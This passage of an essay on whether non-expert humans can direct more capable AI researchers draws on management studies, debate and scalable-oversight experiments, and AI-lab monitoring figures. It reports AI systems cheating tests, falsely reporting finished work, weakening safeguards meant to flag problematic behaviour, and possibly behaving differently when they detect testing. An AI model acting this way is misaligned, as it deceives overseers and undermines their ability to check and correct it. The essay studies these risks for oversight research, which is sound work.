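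Bias can also do harm that the quality of the approved projects doesn't reflect. Li told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like a club may discourage people, such as students from minorities or rural institutions, from entering it.

Specialists can also be too hard on their own field. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to proposals in a grant competition at a major research university. The evaluators were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise, as Foss (2014) notes in *Evaluating New Ideas*. Foss suggests that the academic folklore about rejections coming from reviewers in rival disciplines may be wrong.

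The two results point in opposite directions, perhaps because reviewers at a national funder can help their field by supporting its projects, while evaluators in a one-off competition have less to gain. Close experts may also notice more faults. If so, their low scores could be accurate, but they would still distort the ranking when different people review different proposals. For example, a proposal that deserves 7 out of 10 would lose to one that deserves 6.5 if a close expert took a point off the first and a more distant evaluator took nothing off the second.

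Letting evaluators see each other's scores may not solve this. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. It made no measurable difference how close the other evaluators' expertise was to their own. Discussion could therefore make a panel more cautious without making it more accurate, and it would make the evaluators' mistakes less independent.

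### Non-experts who judge more capable AI

Several recent experiments have tested whether people can judge AI systems that know more than they do. In one approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each system will expose the other's errors.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps non-experts judge statements on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when people instead had a single AI adviser that argued for a statement it had been assigned.

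The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two answers. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it, so the plausible range for the final accuracy is about 47 to 68 per cent. The judges might therefore have done no better than chance after the debate. They also started well below 50 per cent, while people with a single adviser started at 51, so part of the rise may be a return to a more typical level.

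Judges were more often correct when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues combined this experiment with one in which people also discussed the debate, 61 per cent of all answers given after the debate were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those in which judges were at least 85 per cent confident. But judges were that confident in only 28 per cent of their answers. A non-expert could act on those answers and send the rest to someone else.

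Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after questioning an early ChatGPT model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

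People caught some of the model's errors. Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 40 of these cases they had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. But people lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones. Showing them arguments for both sides made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

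| Judges | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Non-experts (Carro and colleagues) | One AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of non-experts, with votes weighted by confidence (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| Non-experts (Recchia and colleagues) | Conversation with the AI | 55% | 71% |
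| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The last three rows show results for weaker AI models as judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's judgments but made Gemma's much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse with debate, but the drop was not statistically significant.

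Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, a weaker AI system judged whether a stronger one had solved coding and logic problems correctly. They then added a critic that could agree or disagree with each solution. The critic raised judges' scores in three of five pairings of systems, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

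The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its criticisms instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The benefit came largely from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters most when good work is rare. In the proposal example, if the judge approved 11 per cent of bad proposals instead of 20 per cent, the share of approved proposals that are good would rise from 31 to 45 per cent.

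Earlier results seemed more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the system for longer. Much of the success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the AI's. That strategy helps less as AI systems learn more of what people know. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but Kenton and colleagues found smaller or no benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

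### AI systems as judges of research

A leader who lacks expertise could ask an AI system for an expert opinion. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists rated 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. AI reviewers made more factually incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers did, but their correct criticisms were more often important.

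Adding AI reviewers may help less than adding people, because two AI reviewers raised the same issue 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers. In the proposal example, a second judge was useful only if they made different mistakes from the first. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that discussing a debate made panels of seven different AI models and personas more accurate, but not panels of copies of one model.

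Criticising a finished paper is easier than predicting whether an idea will work, and the evidence on ideas is less favourable. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that AI ratings of research ideas never correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports that some AI judges gave proposals about the same scores as people on average but ranked them quite differently. A judge could match the human average by giving every proposal the same score, which would not help anyone choose between them.

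Matching experts is a low bar, however, because they often disagree with each other. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for the same 50 proposals correlated at only 0.56. The scores of the best three AI judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the study treats as comparable. This comparison slightly favours the AI judges, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual quirks. If a third expert's scores correlated at 0.56 with each of the others', they would correlate at about 0.63 with the average. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that an AI judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other, but the test covered only ten pairs of reports.

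Agreement with experts does not show that a judge is right, because experts can share the same mistake. None of these comparisons measured which ideas later succeeded.

For questions with a definite answer, several specialists can together assess work that none of them fully understands. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who cannot identify the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has five possible answers and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. If an AI system gives the ruled-out answer 5 per cent of the time, it is probably giving each of the other three wrong answers equally often, so it is wrong about 20 per cent of the time. The method can measure a system's accuracy when nobody knows the answers, but it can't be used to judge a research direction that has no list of possible answers.

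### Why most AI safety research lacks a check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why research on making AI safe depends so much on opinion (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Safety research includes both, but its main question, whether a powerful AI system would behave well when it could do serious harm, is fuzzy.

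Researchers can't safely answer that question by looking at outcomes, because that would mean giving the system a chance to do the harm. They rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, measurements of the system's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. A computer can score many of these tests, but it can't determine how well a good score predicts behaviour in a more dangerous situation. People who make AI systems more capable have an easier task, because they can usually test a new system directly, change the training and test again.

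Most sciences can recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research, a company might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers that the reassuring evidence was wrong.

Combining several pieces of evidence also takes judgement. Suppose each of five tests would miss a dangerous system in one case in five. All five will miss it in about one case in 3,000 if their failures are unrelated, but in one case in five if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. The results alone may not show which is true. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems doing research to make more similar mistakes than human researchers do, because copies of a system share the same training.

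They also warn that training AI researchers to win human approval will leave mainly the errors that people are least likely to notice. In the proposal example, the judge approved 20 per cent of the bad proposals. If an AI system learned to write bad proposals that the same judge approved 60 per cent of the time, only 13 per cent of the approved proposals would be good, barely more than if the judge had chosen at random.

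## The argument from human managers to people who direct AI researchers

People at the leading AI companies already direct AI researchers that are better than they are at some tasks. The studies of human managers can be used to argue either way about whether these people need to know the work. A pessimist would argue from the universities and research laboratories that they do, and an optimist would argue from the Chilean hospitals that they don't.

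### How much research AI systems already lead

In August 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude led 26 per cent of the company's own research and development, by one of the measures that the company introduced the following month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Leading", one level below full autonomy, means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. Claude also worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research and ran none of it entirely alone, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

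Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work in February. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic calculated the share by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages. Claude examined how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI had done.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, finish a job without help. In October the agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which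 tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The success rate also varied widely by task, at 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

People still do much of the directing. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

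Unlike generalist managers, most of the people in these reports have done the kind of research they now delegate to agents. The agents now outperform them at some tasks but fail at others. The two arguments are about what will happen if the expertise gap widens, or if people who have never done research take over directing the agents.

### The pessimist's four premises

A pessimist can reason as follows.

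1. Specialists do better under leaders who know the core work.
2. The leaders' knowledge causes the improvement.
3. The knowledge helps in ways that still apply when the specialists are AI systems.
4. People who direct AI researchers will lack this knowledge.

Therefore, those people will direct badly.

Support for the first premise depends on the kind of leader. Technical skill mattered in most of the studies of laboratory supervisors, and economics departments improved more under more highly cited chairs. Results for hospital chief executives are mixed. Someone who assigns agents tasks and reads their output is more like a supervisor than a chief executive, so the studies most relevant to AI support the pessimist.

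The second premise is weaker, because selection could explain many of these results. The best sign that knowledge itself helps comes from technology companies run by inventors. The companies' patents improved most in the fields their chief executives knew, though selection may have played a part there too.

"Knowledge" means different things in the first and fourth premises. Most of the studies measured how much leaders knew about their field (absolute expertise), whereas AI progress first reduces how much they know compared with their staff (relative expertise). A trained researcher who directs a more able AI researcher has lost none of that training. The pessimist therefore has to show that knowing a field stops being useful once the staff know it much better, and none of the studies of human leaders tested this.

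Directors could also lose absolute expertise. Companies might put people who have never done research in charge of agents, because agents will take instructions from anyone. The field might also move away from what its human experts learned. Bowkis and colleagues, who explained why safety research is hard to check, expect AI-written safety assessments to increasingly use concepts and structures that people don't recognise. A director's training in today's methods might then be of little use.

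Even if all four premises are true, the claim that humans would direct AI researchers "badly" needs a comparison. A hospital board can choose between a doctor and a manager, but if AI researchers surpass everyone at the work, there is no human director with relative expertise to appoint. The remaining options are to choose among people with differing knowledge of the field, appoint another AI system as director, or do less of the research. Showing that human directors would fall short of an ideal expert does not show which of these options is best.

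### Which benefits of expertise apply to AI staff

The third premise depends on how expertise helps. Goodall offered six explanations, and they fare very differently when the staff are AI systems.

Credibility probably matters least when the researchers are AI agents. An agent does not resign because it thinks its director is a fool, and it does not need to have seen the director excel at the work. AI researchers may not cause the problem described by the Chilean doctor, who thought that colleagues could silence any outsider. But they may object too little. When a surgeon refuses an order, even a manager without medical expertise learns that something may be wrong with it. If an agent carries out a bad plan without protest, the director gets no such warning and has to find the mistake unaided.

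Working conditions matter mainly because unhappy specialists leave or stop trying. As far as anyone knows, AI agents don't leave or stop trying because they are unhappy. Signalling is also aimed at people, so appointing a famous scientist may still attract donors and human colleagues, but it won't change what an agent can do.

Setting high standards could become more important when the researchers are AI systems. A head of department influences quality mostly by hiring, and each new colleague brings standards learned elsewhere. The people who train an AI system decide directly what counts as good work, and every copy of the system then works to that standard. If they cannot tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones, every copy will learn to produce arguments that only seem sound.

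The explanation that experts take a longer view applies whether the staff are people or AI agents. A director who cuts promising research after one bad quarter does the same damage either way. But this explanation had the least evidence even for human staff.

That leaves the knowledge that informs strategy, which includes judging results and choosing what to do next. The pessimist's case is strongest here. According to Bowkis and colleagues, human judgement is systematically flawed when it comes to steering a body of research, which involves deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They expect people's role in AI-led safety research to shrink until it resembles that of a funding body, which judges what others have done and divides up the money.

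This would change which skills a director needs. In the earlier example of an eminent surgeon and a trained manager, the surgeon was the better choice if judging work took up more than 40 per cent of the job. If agents took over scheduling, coding and reporting, and judging rose to 80 per cent of the job, the surgeon would score 8 and the manager 4. OpenAI expects a similar shift, with researchers spending more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

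The shift will not favour experts if AI systems also take over the judging. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's success rate was 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project is a smaller decision than choosing the project, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. But the trend suggests that human judgement may not remain the scarce ingredient for long.

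### The optimist's argument from Chile

The optimistic argument has two premises: trained managers without medical degrees ran Chilean hospitals about as well as trained doctors did, and directing AI researchers is like running a hospital. Its conclusion is that skill at managing is enough.

The argument's first premise is based on a single comparison in one country, and the margin of error is too wide to rule out a real advantage for doctors.

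The second premise has a bigger problem, because a hospital's chief executive does not direct treatment. Several layers of doctors stand between the chief executive and the patient, and they judge one another's work every day. OpenAI's researchers assign tasks to agents, step in when something goes wrong and decide what to do with the results, much as a senior doctor does on a ward. A Chilean chief executive is more like the head of an AI company. The Chilean results might reassure a board that wanted a trained manager in that post, provided that the people directing the research understood it.

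The conclusion would not follow even if the two jobs were alike. The Chilean study compared hospitals with and without a chief executive who had a medical degree, and all of those hospitals employed many doctors. At most, it shows that having one more medically trained person, at the top, made little difference. It would support the optimist only if it included hospitals where nobody but the specialists under review could tell good treatment from bad.

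### Whether skill at leading people carries over

There is better evidence that managing people and managing AI agents take similar skills. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people each lead six teams of three human followers and six of three AI followers. The AI followers were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each team worked on puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down, and each member had some clues that the others lacked. The leader had to draw out the clues, combine them and estimate how likely each of five answers was.

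People who led human teams well usually led AI teams well. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error, with a plausible range of 0.72 to 0.88. It was still 0.69 after Weidmann and colleagues controlled for fluid intelligence, typing speed and how well each leader solved such puzzles alone. Therefore, some general skill at leading carried over, in addition to being quick at the task.

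Good leaders of both human and AI teams asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers. Writing more words alone did not help. The main difference was that leaders who expressed more positive emotion got clearly better results from people, while the link was weak with AI followers. This fits the idea that credibility and morale matter less when the staff are AI systems.

The experiment supports the optimist's case less than the correlation suggests, because the followers knew more than their leader only about their own clues. The puzzles needed no outside knowledge, so a leader who had collected all the clues could work out the answer. The experiment therefore tested how well people lead followers who hold missing information, which a leader can get by asking good questions. But a director who asks an AI researcher to prove a theorem may receive a complete proof and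 still be unable to judge it.

In support of the pessimist, the best predictor of a leader's total contribution was skill at solving the same kind of puzzle alone. Weidmann and colleagues expected this because they had designed the individual test to match the team task. Still, knowing the work helped people lead AI agents, though it left most of the difference between leaders unexplained. Replacing an average leader with a good one raised a team's results by 0.65 standard deviations, and by about 0.55 after allowing for the leaders' measured skills at the task.

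Companies may not find good directors by asking for volunteers. People keener to lead AI teams were more likely to overrate their own performance, and so were the self-nominated managers of human teams.

Researchers already differ greatly in how much they use agents. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Some of that tenfold gap may reflect skill at directing agents, but people with different jobs also need different amounts of computing.

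### What a hospital manager can rely on

A chief executive from outside medicine can rely on people and rules to make up for what they don't know. A medical director can say whether a surgeon's results are acceptable. Licensing bodies have tested every doctor, and a doctor who hides mistakes risks losing their career and perhaps being sued. The profession has also taught most doctors to put patients first. A trained manager may have done well in Chile only because these safeguards were in place.

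Some of these protections have counterparts in AI companies. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But a medical licence is useful because the doctor who passed the examination is recognisably the same doctor ten years later. AI companies replace their models several times a year, so evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

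Protections also fail when the adviser's own work is in question, as at Bristol, where the medical director was one of the surgeons with poor results. A research director who asks one copy of an AI system to vouch for another copy's research has a similar problem.

Professional norms also keep the specialists' aims roughly in line with the hospital's. Expertise alone does not ensure this, since the Indian laboratory directors who blocked their council's reform were experienced scientists. But they opposed it openly, and the head of the council could wait for their contracts to end. An AI researcher that pursued different aims might not reveal them.

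#### A much wider gap

A hospital manager cannot operate on a heart but can follow a surgeon's account of why one operation is riskier than another. Both are human, and perhaps fifteen years of training separate them. No study of human leaders includes specialists who far surpass everyone else in their field, so using those studies to predict what happens across such a gap means extrapolating far beyond the data. Bowkis and colleagues think that making a superintelligent system safe may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

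One plan for dealing with this is to have each generation of AI researchers help assess the next. The gap between neighbouring generations would stay small even as the gap between people and the newest system grew. But errors accumulate. If each assessment independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, ten in a row will all be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

#### Rare and hidden failures

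The studies of hospitals and universities measured average performance, which can reveal little about disasters. Suppose that hospitals run by managers had one scandal on the scale of Bristol in every 1,000 years of operation, and hospitals run by doctors had one in every 2,000. Following the 88 reformed Chilean hospitals for three years covers 264 years of operation. Researchers would expect about a quarter of a scandal if managers ran all the hospitals and an eighth if doctors did. They would most likely see none in either case, so they could miss that managers were twice as dangerous in this respect.

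In AI safety research, people most want to avoid rare disasters. If one of a director's decisions allows the release of a system that causes enormous harm, it doesn't help that their decisions are good on average.

Failures may also be hidden. Bristol's heart specialists at least had data showing that their results were poor. AI systems have sometimes produced false evidence of success, especially on hard tasks. On coding problems with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of cases, according to company figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

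#### More work than anyone can read

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, KSL reports. Automatic monitoring screened each action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 a month. A second system examined the agents' finished work. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human reviewer, according to IT之家.

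Hospital chief executives don't read patients' notes either, but a doctor or nurse has seen every patient. At Anthropic, no person has seen most of the agents' work. Experts face this problem too. If a researcher needs an hour to check a day's work by an agent, then 3.1 agent-days take about three hours to check, and eight take the whole working day. Past that point, extra expertise helps only if it makes someone faster at checking or better at choosing what to check.

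A slower pace would give people more time to read. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Slowing down could delay the growth of the gap in expertise, but it would not narrow the gap.

### What directors can do with AI that they cannot do with people

Some differences between AI and human researchers weaken the case for pessimism about non-expert directors. A university president who wants to understand a historian's work can reasonably ask for an explanation only once or twice. An AI researcher can explain the same result twenty times, at any level of difficulty, to a director who keeps asking basic questions. The director can also ask several fresh copies that haven't seen each other's answers. If the answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong, and the director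 can notice the contradiction without knowing the subject.

Explanations help only as far as people can use them. In one of the experiments on judging stronger AI, people who questioned a model did worse than if they had accepted its answers. Agreement between copies of a model is also weaker evidence than disagreement, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Repeated testing may be the greatest advantage that people who direct AI researchers have over managers of humans. A surgeon who operates on 50 babies a year would need 60 years to perform 3,000 operations. A company can give an AI researcher 3,000 test problems in a day, including some with planted errors, and so get better evidence of its reliability than anyone has ever had about a newly appointed professor. If the AI fails none of them, its true failure rate on similar problems is probably below one in 1,000.

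The phrase "on problems like those" matters, however, because real research may differ from the test, and a system may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that builds a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might never think to look for it.

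Other AI systems can also check the work. In CORE-Bench, a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to confirm the results. AI systems managed this about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. A director who understands none of the code could have a second system rerun every experiment the first one reports. This would expose invented results and many programming errors, but it would not show whether the experiment was a good way to answer the question.

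### Carlsmith on judging automated safety research

Writers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, have discussed for years how people could judge research by AI systems more able than themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the most detailed hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), where he distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. For example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how carefully their colleagues reviewed it.

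Generalist managers mostly judge processes, such as a doctor's training and record, because they cannot judge the operation itself. Carlsmith points out that judging processes is harder with AI. People usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they may have much less reason to believe it of an AI system. People directing AI researchers would then have to rely more on judging the output, which is the part that takes expertise.

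How hard that is depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a measurement has improved | Making a model cheat less often on tests |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether a model trained to write insecure code misbehaves in other ways |
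| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out an overall strategy, or a case that a system is safe |

A generalist could judge experimental research but would need a good deal of help with conceptual research. Even experts have a poor record there, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how people can best judge work they don't fully understand, and people could use the results when they automate conceptual research.

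Some recent evidence supports the first step. In a study that Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog in August 2026, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. The study scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect safety score it closed, so raising a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 would count as three quarters. The agents' best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. A layperson could have identified the best method from the scores. Whether a model that scores well would also be honest when much more was at stake is a question of the third kind.

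Carlsmith is also hopeful only about AI researchers who are about as good as the best human experts, so the expertise gap between them and the human experts directing them would be small. He doubts that a crowd of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even with AI systems to break it into pieces and debate it for them. Human string theorists might be equally unable to judge an AI's physics if it were far beyond their own.

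He suggests an experiment to test this directly. Researchers would train an AI system without showing it certain recent results in string theory, then ask physicists from other fields, who could not judge such work, to use the system to reach those results. If the physicists succeeded, that would be evidence that directors can get sound work from specialists they can't evaluate. Repeating the experiment with trained managers instead of physicists would show how much a scientific background adds.

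He also suggests grading problems by difficulty. If people can mark answers at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they could train a system at level 1 and test it at level 2. Good results would be some reason to trust it at level 3. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such approaches are among the leading candidates, but nobody could check the prediction about level 3. Carlsmith shares their worry that a flawed safety case may allow no second attempt.

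#### Objections from sceptics

In a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thinks the problem may have no solution. The reader argues that companies can measure progress in AI capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether a system is aligned. Capabilities research might therefore be inherently easier to automate, however much work goes into automating safety research. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because revenue is a slow and noisy guide to whether a research idea was good. Still, a director of capabilities research will eventually learn of most mistakes, which may not be true of a director of safety research.

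*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI systems of nearly human ability might go well at first, and that people might then grow complacent and stop looking closely just as errors became more serious. Carlsmith also describes a partial handover, in which AI researchers carry on without waiting for approval while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only if they find a problem. This keeps research fast, but it offers no protection if the people have stopped looking or cannot recognize a problem.

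Another objection is that directors may ask the wrong question. A reader replying to Bowkis and colleagues on LessWrong gives the example of aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. The engineers were checking whether the automation met its specification, while human factors researchers from outside engineering saw that pilots were losing track of what it was doing. The example counts against the view that a director needs only to know the specialists' field, since the engineers knew theirs very well. It does not favour generalist managers either, because the outsiders who found the problem were experts in how people use machines. A company could respond by choosing directors from several fields, so that some would question what others took for granted.
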